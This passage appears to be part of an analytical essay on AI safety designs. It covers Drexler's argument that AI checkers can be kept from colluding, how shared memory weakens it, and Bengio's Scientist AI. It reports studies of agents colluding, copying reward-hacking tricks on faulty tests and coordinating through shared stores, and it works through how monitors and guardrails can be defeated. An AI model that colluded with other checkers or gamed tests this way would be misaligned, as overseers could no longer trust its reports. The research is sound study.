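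Another objection was that people would leave the process. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another's execution of it. The company then has little reason to keep the executive and may combine the systems and tell them to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

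They differed on how likely it was. Drexler's report separates tactics from strategy. He argues that machines will take over decisions in which speed is critical, but that strategy moves slowly enough for people to compare options, and that the people at the top will want to keep their power. In his talk, he gave the example of a military commander who asks for plans that trade effects on the enemy against civilian deaths and international opinion, and then chooses one. This seems right about commanders and chief executives. It is less reassuring about the many smaller decisions that people take no particular pride in making, such as which refunds to pursue, which are among the first that consumers have handed to agents like Dots.

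Ngo expected unified agents to eventually overtake collections of services because they would be structured more efficiently and would work harder to improve themselves. Drexler thought such agents would offer little that services could not, but he wrote that somebody would probably build them unless others actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build. He hoped that by then people would have services good enough to defend against them.

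### Shah, McCluskey and the speed of development

Peter McCluskey (2019) reviewed the report in a blog post, *Drexler on AI risk*, and liked its general approach. He saw it as a way to reduce the risk that the first AGI would conquer the world and to preserve corrigibility, meaning people's ability to correct a system or shut it down. He found it more reassuring than the usual picture and closer to ordinary software practice, but thought services might be slower to develop and less powerful than an AI that repeatedly improves itself.

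Drexler disputes the comparison because an AI that improves itself has to do AI research, and putting all of that research inside one agent does not make it easier. Separate systems can design chips, invent training methods and search for better networks, and each advance speeds up the others. People can monitor this research and set its direction without approving every step. He grants that systems that act on the world need closer human involvement, so his reply is more convincing about the pace of research than about the pace of deployment, where Gwern's argument about slow human checks still applies.

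Shah's summary drew attention to a more basic weakness, which is that Drexler's forecast depends on the methods of the day. Shah describes the core idea as predicting how AI will develop from how it develops now, without assuming a superintelligent agent at the end. That is a sensible way to forecast, but in 2018 developers mostly trained one system for one task. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model, the month after Drexler's report came out.

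### Drexler's second look

In July 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract model fitted the new situation quite well, though language models were very unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services. Instead, a single model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to each job by further training or just by changing the prompt.

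He took this as evidence that general abilities make specialized services easier to build. But he conceded that it considerably weakened his claim that a general agent would be much more complicated than a set of services. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had believed, and he expected people to build them. The racing car has turned out to be a poor comparison for a language model, because the model retains thousands of abilities that its current task does not need.

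Drexler thought events had supported his view of pooled learning, since developers train a language model on the writing of millions of people and then release it to everyone. He still regarded lasting memory as strictly optional. The technology doesn't require it, though products like Dots now use it as a selling point.

The option is more important than he suggested, because of another observation he made in 2023. He wrote that a language model can be intelligent without having goals, yet can readily play the part of a system that has them. Depending on the prompt, it may pursue a small task or propose a plan for conquering the world. In a stateless service, the developer and the user write the prompt, but with retrieval memory the model may have written some of it, so the part it plays today can depend on how it described its job last week. The limits on a task then have to hold against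 what is in the memory store as well as the user's request.

The change also affects Drexler's hope that services would check one another. He pictured a proposer and a critic with different training and knowledge, but a company can now make both by giving one model two prompts.

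## Drexler's argument against collusion, and what shared workspaces do to it

When one model plays both the proposer and the critic, the critic may be too lenient with the proposer. Collusion is covert cooperation between AI components against the purposes of the people using them. Some researchers have rejected the idea of using advanced AI systems to check each other because they expected collusion. Drexler argues in section 20 of his 2019 report that developers can readily avoid it.

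The section is about question-answering systems. Drexler grants that each one may be superhumanly capable and have reasons to deceive people. He then looks for arrangements in which the systems could not easily collude to deceive them. If developers can find one, adding untrustworthy components can make the whole more trustworthy.

### The conditions in 2019 and 2025

The 2019 report lists five conditions that tend to disrupt collusion:

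- many actors, so that a conspiracy has to be large;
- sensitivity to defectors, so that collusion fails unless everyone takes part;
- diversity, such as different histories or opposed objectives;
- single-move decisions, with most actions hidden from the other actors;
- no common knowledge of many of the circumstances that matter for a plan.

Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do.

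Drexler argues that ordinary good engineering favours the first list. Developers who want better answers will ask several different systems for proposals and use several different critics, any one of which could expose a deception. They will give each system little information beyond what its own problem requires. He also considers it natural to apply "fixed (hence memory-free)" systems to many problems, and says that this incidentally yields "history-blind, single-move decisions".

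The inference marked by "hence" was reasonable for the translation systems Drexler had in mind, but it does not hold for a component with retrieval memory, even if nobody ever changes the model.

Drexler published a revised version of the argument, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, in his newsletter *AI Prospects* in January 2025. It adds a sixth condition, constrained communication, which developers can meet by designing a sparse network of links between components. It also drops the words "hence memory-free". In the revised version, developers apply "fixed models" to a series of problems because they want stable results, and this "in effect" produces the same history-blind decisions as before.

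The new wording is more careful, but the conclusion still depends on the premise that Drexler removed. Fixed models make decisions independently of history only if nothing supplies them with that history. The sixth condition partly makes up for the missing premise, because a designer who has to approve every link between components will also have to decide whether they may share storage.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* also describes a larger organization around the question-answerers. AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among the plans with AI advice, specialized agents carry them out, and other systems monitor budgets and milestones. A plan that takes months needs records, so at least some of these systems will have to read records of what the others have done.

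### Two checkers who could cover for each other

A small game shows why single-move decisions matter. Suppose two AI components check each other's work. Each can cover for the other's faults or report them, and they choose at the same time.

| | B covers | B reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A covers | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A reports | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses the same payoffs in simulations with language models. If B covers, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by covering. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and nothing by covering. A does better to report either way, and so does B. Both therefore report and get 1 each, and the collusion that would have given them 3 each fails.

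Now let the same two components meet every day and remember what happened. Each follows a simple rule: cover until the other reports me, then report for ever. Let w again be the weight on the next round. If A always covers, it expects

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w).

If it reports today, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w).

Covering is worth at least as much as reporting when w is 0.5 or more. When w is 0.9, covering is worth 30 and reporting is worth 14. When w is 0.4, covering is worth 5 and reporting is worth about 5.7, so the collusion breaks down.

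Memory alone is therefore not enough to sustain collusion. If w = 0, A compares 3 with 5 and reports, even if its records are complete. BoMAI, which remembers everything but seeks reward only in the present episode, would report its partner if each round were a separate episode.

Valuing the future is not enough either. Suppose w = 0.9 but B is stateless and always covers. A can report B every day and collect 50 in total, because B never learns of it. B's memory, combined with A's concern for later rounds, would restrain A, but A's own memory does not.

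Uncertainty about meeting again works like a lower w. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which tests language models in games of this kind, calls the expectation of further rounds the "shadow of the future". If the chance of another round is c, collusion needs w × c to be at least 0.5, so with w = 0.9 the operators could end it by keeping c below about 0.56. They could also pay more for reports. If catching a colluder pays T instead of 5, the threshold becomes

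w ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1),

which is 0.75 for a payment of 9 and 0.9 for a payment of 21. A component that earns 21 for each report has a strong reason to invent faults, though, so somebody would have to verify them.

Language models do not follow this arithmetic closely. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with access to between 0 and 80 past rounds. The models were told that another round was very likely, typically 99 per cent, and that they should maximise their long-term total. The paper reports that longer recall reduced cooperation. If that holds for collusion too, a long record might sometimes break it up, perhaps because old betrayals stay visible.

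### Private notes and a shared folder

How well Drexler's conditions hold depends heavily on who can read the memory. In the table, private memory is a store that only one component reads, and the shared workspace is a set of files that every component can read and change.

| Condition | Private memory | Shared workspace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many actors | Survives | Weaker, because one note can reach them all |
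| Sensitivity to defectors | Survives | Survives only if reports leave the workspace |
| Diversity | Survives and may increase | Weaker, because histories become alike |
| Constrained communication | Mostly survives | Fails |
| Single, hidden moves | Moves repeat but can stay hidden | Fails |
| No common knowledge | Weakens slowly | Fails |

Private memory only partly weakens Drexler's argument. It increases diversity, since two copies of a model that have worked on different jobs for a year will have different notes. But it also lets a component keep track of a partner it meets repeatedly, and it can help spread a message over many answers, as with Armstrong's oracles. Having many components still gives some protection against collusion.

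Suppose operators pair ten components at random every day, and each one retaliates only against partners that have reported it. A component that reports its partner gains 2 today and loses 2 whenever the two meet again, on average one day in nine. Collusion then lasts only if

(1/9) × w / (1 − w) ≥ 1,

that is, if w is at least 0.9. With 100 components the threshold is 0.99. If the components instead record in a shared folder who has reported whom, every future partner can retaliate, and the threshold returns to 0.5 whatever their number.

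A shared workspace also removes the sparse network in Drexler's revised list. Ten components in a chain have nine links, while a folder that all ten can read and write connects all 45 pairs. If every component must read the same file before it starts, and the file includes this rule, its contents become common knowledge in the strict sense that each component knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Drexler has suggested denying components a shared clock to make it harder for them to coordinate the timing of their actions, but file timestamps would give them one.

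Having many critics protects people only if the critics fail independently. Suppose each of ten critics has a 30 per cent chance of reporting a particular deception. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But if a note in the shared folder has a 20 per cent chance of leading all of them to treat the matter as settled, the chance that none reports it is at least 20 per cent, however many critics there are. Even if a critic does object, its report may not reach people if it goes into a file that the other critics can edit.

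Developers can avoid much of this with ordinary file permissions. They can let a critic read the proposal but not the proposer's notes or the other critics' verdicts, and have it send its report directly to a person. The components would lose some of the convenience of a shared folder, such as seeing at once what another component has already tried.

### Collusion that outlived its reward

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested directly whether memory keeps collusion going. Two agents each checked a Python function for bugs and then decided whether to accept the other's finding. The rules allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, which was at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200 characters. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject every time. Accepting usually earned a higher reward, because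 the reward depended on whether the verdict matched the quality of the work. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted.

Once a pair of agents had colluded in this way twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted from that point under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. When told that rewards had stopped, the pairs still colluded in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of episodes for the three models respectively. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history, but deleting only part of the memory usually did not. With one model, GPT-6-Luna, deleting the shared chat ended the collusion, whereas after the agents' private reflections were deleted, they still colluded in 66 per cent of episodes.

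The result supports the emphasis on memory, but the repeated game does not explain it, because with no more rewards to come, neither agent had anything to lose by following the rule. The agents were more likely treating their past acceptances as a precedent.

This collusion was also mild, since the agents were waiving a rule they could not satisfy. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Replacing one agent was less effective. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Using different models therefore gave limited protection, though Drexler's idea of diversity includes opposed objectives, and the agents in each of these pairs had the same objective.

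### Cheating that spreads by example

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents were instructed not to use special tricks to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it used such a trick to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected.

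The 17 experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session as an agent. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, supplied four-fifths of the agents. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 per cent of team agents cheated, even though the file was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

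In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. This is encouraging for Drexler, because the reviewer caught the cheating despite having every similarity to the workers that he warns about. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it there went on to cheat.

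Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 per cent after three rounds. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

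Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. In a smaller test with one unlabelled cheat visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite a warning. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Imitation requires less than collusion because the agents need no common aim. An agent that copies a teammate's trick gains nothing from the teammate's silence and has no bargain to keep, so it can copy the trick with w = 0. Vaid suggests that agents copy because the label "accepted" works as permission and because the cheat shows them a method that passes. Many agents openly gave the acceptance as their reason. A message from the cheater recommending the trick made no difference, as 53 of 84 agents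 copied it with the message and 54 without. Colluders would have had a reason to hide the trick from the operators and to discredit anyone who warned against it.

Imitation can start even under conditions that would prevent collusion. A stateless critic that makes a single decision still reads whatever examples the software puts in its prompt, and in a larger team, more agents read each example. Of Drexler's conditions, constrained communication protects most directly against imitation, because an agent cannot copy an example it hasn't seen.

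The form of a shared store also affects what it passes on. When agents continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the notes carried over very little of the cheating, at least in programming tasks of this kind.

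Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents meant to work separately have coordinated through shared stores during cybersecurity tests, and there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report it.

### Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to cooperate whatever arrangements people make. In an online discussion of Drexler's argument, he imagined 20 systems much smarter than any person, all of which would do better by working together than by betraying one another. He thinks people who expect to trap such systems into mutual betrayal overestimate themselves. Each system could work out how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

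This would not require memory or messages. Go back to the single-round game, and suppose A regards its own choice as evidence of what B will choose, because they reason alike. Let q be the probability that they choose the same thing. Covering is then worth 3q, and reporting is worth

q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Covering is the better choice when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two copies of one model with similar prompts could well exceed that. Wiping their memories would not lower q, and might raise it by making the copies more alike.

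This kind of cooperation is harder for a large group because it is sensitive to defectors. If one honest report is enough to expose the scheme, all 19 of a system's partners have to stay silent. If each does so independently with a probability of 95 per cent, the chance that they all do is 38 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 83 per cent. Copies of one model would not choose independently, so the chance that they all stay silent could be much higher.

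Drexler replied that Yudkowsky's point was not an argument relevant to his proposal. He wrote that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem, not handwaving". People who call collusion inevitable have to show that it would occur under every arrangement, while he needs only some arrangements that prevent it. He also doesn't assume that the systems have limited intelligence. In a footnote to the 2019 report, he argues that systems clever enough to infer each other's existence would also infer that some of the others are judges and competitors quite unlike themselves, and would recognize that collusion is risky.

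Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof either. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences contains one that would betray the rest, but wanted to know which systems developers can produce with present training methods. He could believe that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate, but doubted that they could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones six months later. Drexler thought they could, by doing bounded tasks in engineering, planning and security testing that would build up defences in advance.

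Yudkowsky also worried that AIs whose job is to detect each other's lies have to think about minds and deception, whether or not they cooperate. He considered it safer, though still very dangerous, to build one system that thinks only about an engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it begins to think about minds.

Drexler is right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But a company about to deploy 20 components needs to know whether those components will collude, and the existence of some safe arrangement does not settle that. Adam Jermyn, another participant in the discussion, made a similar point about copies of one model. He thought they were reasonably likely to collude in ways that nobody yet knew how to prevent.

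In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler accepts that copies of a model need careful treatment. They will always "collude" in the trivial sense that identical inputs produce identical answers, and they may also support each other's deceptions when the inputs differ. For some purposes, he says, developers have to treat several copies as a single source of information. A company that makes its proposer and critic from one model would then need a different model for the critic before counting the critic's approval as a second opinion.

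## Bengio's Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals of its own

Drexler hoped to get reliable answers from untrustworthy systems by making it hard for them to cooperate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a single checker that people can trust because it has no aims of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this design Scientist AI. It answers questions with probabilities. They intend it to help human scientists, check actions that AI agents propose, and help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

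Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have since given CAN$300 million. The system is still in development. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a gift from the chipmaker NVIDIA of computing resources needed to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The safety claims therefore concern a design and rest more on arguments than on tests.

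### From observations to a probability

The 2025 design has two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories of what causes what, and weighs each one by how short it is and how well it explains the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | theory),

where L is the length of the theory in bits. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and averages over the theories:

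P(Y | X) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory).

Suppose an AI agent is about to pay a deposit to a hotel that has no reviews. There is a 70 per cent probability that the hotel is new, in which case the customer has a 1 per cent chance of losing the money, and a 30 per cent probability that it is a fraud, in which case the chance is 90 per cent. Averaged over both theories, the chance of loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 28 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1 per cent and let the payment through.

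No computer can add up every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum, partly from imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the correct probabilities. They concede that the network may still overlook a good theory, as human scientists do.

The design also treats text differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to continue what people write and may pick up their aims. If the hotel's website calls it the best in Lisbon, Scientist AI records only that the claim appears on the website. It assigns a separate probability to the claim being true, and the owner's wish for guests may explain the claim better than the quality of the rooms does. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

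### Why forgetting is not enough

According to the 2025 paper, Scientist AI has "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals". Situational awareness means knowing its own circumstances, such as that it is an AI and that a bank will act on its answer. Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI is meant to have the intelligence, but to output only probabilities and explanations and to have no preferences.

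Scientist AI keeps nothing between queries. Every query goes to a "fresh instance", so the same question always gets the same result. The paper's reason is that a system with a goal needs a persistent state to keep track of which goal it has.

That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the paper's own example of a goal-directed system, a chess program that prefers winning to losing, can be stateless. The program's preference is in its fixed code or weights, which survive every reset. If those count as persistent state, clearing the memory between queries leaves them, and the goal, in place.

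So the absence of goals has to come from training. Scientist AI learns from a fixed collection of data, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer can improve its score. This is stricter than BoMAI's myopic objective, which still rewards BoMAI for the operator's reaction within an episode. Bengio and colleagues want the score to be independent of the answers' effects because a system that maximized its long-term accuracy might, like the airline's oracle, try to make the world more predictable. The limits on memory and action are a backup, meant to make a hidden goal hard to pursue if one forms despite this training.

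The limits on situational awareness are the least secure. Bengio and colleagues admit that a hidden agent could work out its situation from clues in a question. They suggest not mentioning the AI in the question, or telling it to assume that its answer will have no effect.

A later experiment suggests that clues can also come from inside the network. LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models at one sentence of a text and then asked the models which sentence it was. All the models could tell easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, including dropout, a common training technique. So a model might be able to detect that it is in training even if nothing in the text indicates it. These were ordinary language models answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show that Scientist AI would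 notice or use such a signal.

### Forecasts that steer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) relies less on statelessness. It still defines the predictor as stateless, but calls this only "a further mitigation". Its main requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that developers must never favour one version of the predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rules out rewarding the predictor for good outcomes, as well as releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out to be more accurate.

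An example adapted from the paper shows why the second rule matters. A number z starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at every step. The predictor publishes the probability that z will go up next, and people react so that any forecast from ¼ to ¾ is correct. One version of the predictor always gives ½, and z wanders. Another forecasts ¾ when z is below 5, ¼ when it is above 5, and ½ when it is at 5. This version drives z towards 5, and every probability it gives is correct.

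The second version needs no memory, because each question includes the present value of z. It also looks more accurate. Away from 5, its expected squared error is ¾ × ¼ = 3/16, compared with ½ × ½ = ¼ for the version that doesn't steer. A developer who compared the two versions' results after release would keep the one that steers.

Consequence invariance excludes the steering version by a symmetry. If nothing in the data favours up over down, swapping the two should leave the predictor unchanged, so its forecast of "up" at 3 should equal its forecast of "down" at −3. The steering version gives ¾ for the first and ¼ for the second. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that steered z towards 0 would still pass, since swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because an imperfectly trained predictor will almost certainly break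 it in places.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The 2026 paper therefore asks how often training would produce a dangerous predictor by chance. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it raises the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, even though a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself rates as too risky. The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

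Untrained predictors are sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is a short averaging argument, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never searches for predictors with harmful effects, and R to be small because a serious harm requires many errors in the same direction.

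Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If one predictor in 100 made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

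But the errors may share a cause, as with the ten critics who read the same note. A predictor that failed to predict how flattery can harm a lonely person might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. If one predictor in a million made this mistake, R could be about one in a million, however many replies the harm required. Experiments could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

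### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A predictor's answers might also fail to reflect information that it represents internally. For example, a network might encode that a payment is fraudulent and still give it a low probability of fraud. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The 2026 design is meant to expose such knowledge. A component called the explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "the hotel's address is a car park", and the predictor assigns each a probability. The final answer has to fit these probabilities, and training penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, since a network could have beliefs it cannot express as statements. They argue that a hidden planner would then have to make many coordinated errors,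 which they expect to be rare. This argument depends on the same unproved estimate of R.

Christiano had also suggested in 2016 that a theory could explain the data well and still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that an agenda makes a theory longer and therefore less probable a priori, since ten extra bits divide its prior probability by 1,024. That is a good answer if the agenda explains nothing. But people with agendas wrote much of the data, so a good theory has to include those agendas, and giving one of them influence over the answers may add little length. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

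*AI and World Models* (2026) offers a different criticism, noting that Bengio has not explicitly defined the scope of the world model, which may include people's minds and social lives. The model would have to include them for the system to recognize a manipulative message as harmful. Scientist AI therefore gives up the protection that Drexler got from withholding information from the system, and it must model minds and deception, which Yudkowsky considered safer to avoid.

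### Adding a record, then a loop

Now suppose that software adds to every question a record of the predictor's earlier answers and what happened afterwards. Suppose also that an outer program uses the answers to choose actions.

| Claim about the predictor alone | With a record | With a record and a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training does not reward the effects of answers | Holds, if results never decide which version to keep | Holds on the same condition |
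| The same question always gets the same answer | Fails for the whole system | Fails for the whole system |
| It knows little about its own situation | Fails | Fails |
| It has no lasting goal | Holds, unless training failed or the record supplies one | Fails for the whole system |
| It produces only probabilities and explanations | Holds | Fails for the whole system |

The record should improve the answers. If the last 20 fare forecasts were all too low, the predictor can adjust for that. Its weights don't change, and it still has no incentive to influence anyone.

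But the predictor can learn from the record what it is and how people use it, so leaving the AI out of the question achieves little. The other safeguard now needs careful wording, because "Assume that your answers never affect anything" contradicts a record that shows earlier answers having effects. The 2025 paper warns that when a question assumes something impossible, the correct probability is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective. "Assume that nobody will read this answer" avoids the contradiction because it concerns only the present answer.

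The 2026 paper also allows developers to train a later version on the record, provided that the new training run treats the results as ordinary observations. The first version still gains nothing by shaping the second's data. But a company that kept whichever version had pleased its customers would bring back the selection that favoured the steering forecaster, even if every training run followed the rules.

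Keeping a record can also make the guardrail safer. A guardrail that checks each answer separately may approve a series of small risks that add up. Suppose the odds of a disaster start at one in a million and each answer multiplies them by 1.105, just under the limit for a single answer. After 100 answers, the odds are about 22,000 times higher, and the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention a running risk budget as a possible remedy. They also allow the guardrail to read past queries. A running budget needs a stored total, so it would not work if everything were wiped between queries.

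### An agent built around an honest predictor

The loop changes more. It works like the one Tallinn described to Karnofsky, but with a predictor instead of a planner. The outer program has a goal G and a history h, and at each step it

1. lists some possible actions;
2. asks the predictor for P(G | h, do(a)), the chance of reaching the goal if the program carries out action a;
3. carries out the action with the highest chance;
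4. adds the action and its result to h, and starts again.

Suppose a travel company sets G to "this customer books with us again next year". The program first compares recommending the cheapest flight, which another company sells, with offering the travel company's own flight and a credit towards a later trip. The predictor gives G a probability of 60 per cent for the first and 75 per cent for the second, so the program offers the credit. Six months later, h shows that the customer hasn't used the credit and wants a refund. The predictor now gives G a probability of 40 per cent if the company refunds the money and 85 per cent if it sends a reminder that the credit will expire, so the program sends the reminder.

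Both pairs of probabilities may be accurate, and the predictor has no goal of bringing the customer back. The whole system does pursue that goal across separate purchases, at the customer's expense, because one line of the program sets the goal and h holds the memory.

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent "intentionally or inadvertently" with a loop of this kind. They added that requests for plans could bring back the usual dangerous subgoals even without any reward. If G is a year of uninterrupted service, for example, the predictor may correctly predict that the program is more likely to succeed if nobody can switch it off.

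Bengio and his colleagues propose to use Scientist AI as a guardrail here as well. Before the program acts, Scientist AI answers a second query about how likely the action is to cause harm, and the software blocks the action if the probability is too high. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In the short term, they would make one by adapting an existing language model, which could still have the human-like tendencies that the full design is meant to avoid.

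A guardrail is much more likely to fail in a loop than on single questions, because the program searches for actions that score well. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. It will almost certainly block a single harmful action, but if the program considers 1,000 of them and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the harmful actions serve the goal better than the safe ones, the program will choose one that got through. The 2025 paper calls such errors "false treasures" when a planner finds them in an overconfident world model. Averaging over many theories should make them rarer.

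The 2026 theorem doesn't cover this case. It relies on nothing in training selecting for a harmful combination of errors, but an outer program can find one even when the trained predictor is almost entirely honest. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude agents built on top of the predictor from their guarantee.

An agent of this kind would still have an advantage over one trained to pursue goals, because people could read G in the program, change it, and delete h, whereas they cannot easily find or remove a goal in a network's weights. That advantage shrinks if another AI model proposes the actions in step 1. A model with aims of its own could leave out the options it disfavours, and an honest predictor would compare only the rest. The 2026 paper allows the outer program to consult an untrusted agent of this sort, with the predictor as its guardrail. LawZero says its research now includes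 extending the design to agents.

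## Assistants with retrieval memory: what builds up and whether it can be undone

The program around Bengio's predictor passes it the whole history, h, at every step. Doing the same for an assistant that has served someone for a year would take a lot of computation, because the model would have to process all of that year's history before every reply. Retrieval memory reduces the computation by keeping the history in a store and giving the model only a few passages at a time, but each answer then depends on which passages the software retrieves.

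### Write, summarize, search, insert

A typical system repeats four steps:

1. After a session, the software writes what the user and the assistant said into the store.
2. A language model summarizes the record.
3. When a new request arrives, the software searches the store for the passages closest to it in meaning.
4. It inserts the best k passages into the prompt, and the model answers. The answer becomes part of the next record.

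To search by meaning, the software turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. It usually compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Say the request "flights to Lisbon in May" has the embedding (3, 4). The store holds "refused the 6 a.m. departure to Lisbon" at (4, 3), "sister lives in Lisbon" at (0, 5) and "likes paper receipts" at (4, −3). The similarities are 0.96, 0.8 and 0. If k is 2, the model reads about the early flight and the sister, although the traveller mentioned neither.

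Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured the effects of k and the style of summary. They planted secret codes in old conversations and then tried to get the assistant to reveal them. With Gemma 3 and a store of raw messages, raising k from 1 to 6 increased correct answers about the user from 46 to 66 per cent and the share of codes they could extract from 47 to about 90 per cent. Storing a list of key facts instead of the raw messages cut extraction, averaged over the values of k, from 73 to 29 per cent and lowered correct answers by only about five points.

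One model may write the summaries that another reads. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three memory systems with a stateless condition. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash give the answers, but the much older GPT-4o-mini does the memory systems' language processing, so a strong model may act on notes that a weak one wrote. One of the three systems, Acontext, starts with two built-in skill descriptions, so its store has content before the first conversation.

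### Violations that increase with the history

Suppose an assistant at a medical practice has saved notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the search finds those notes and the model copies details from them into its reply, even though nobody has attacked the system. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Remembering More, Risking More* and ask whether such failures become more common as the memory store grows.

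An email assistant tested on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, accumulated violations both with memory and without it. The email itself was becoming more sensitive as the collapse approached, so counting failures over time would not show whether memory was causing them.

They therefore kept the test requests the same and varied only the memory. Every 200 interactions, they

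1. cleared the assistant and replayed the first ℓ interactions to build up its store;
2. froze the store, so that the test itself could not add to it;
3. gave the assistant the same 40 requests, or probes, and gave them to a copy without memory as well.

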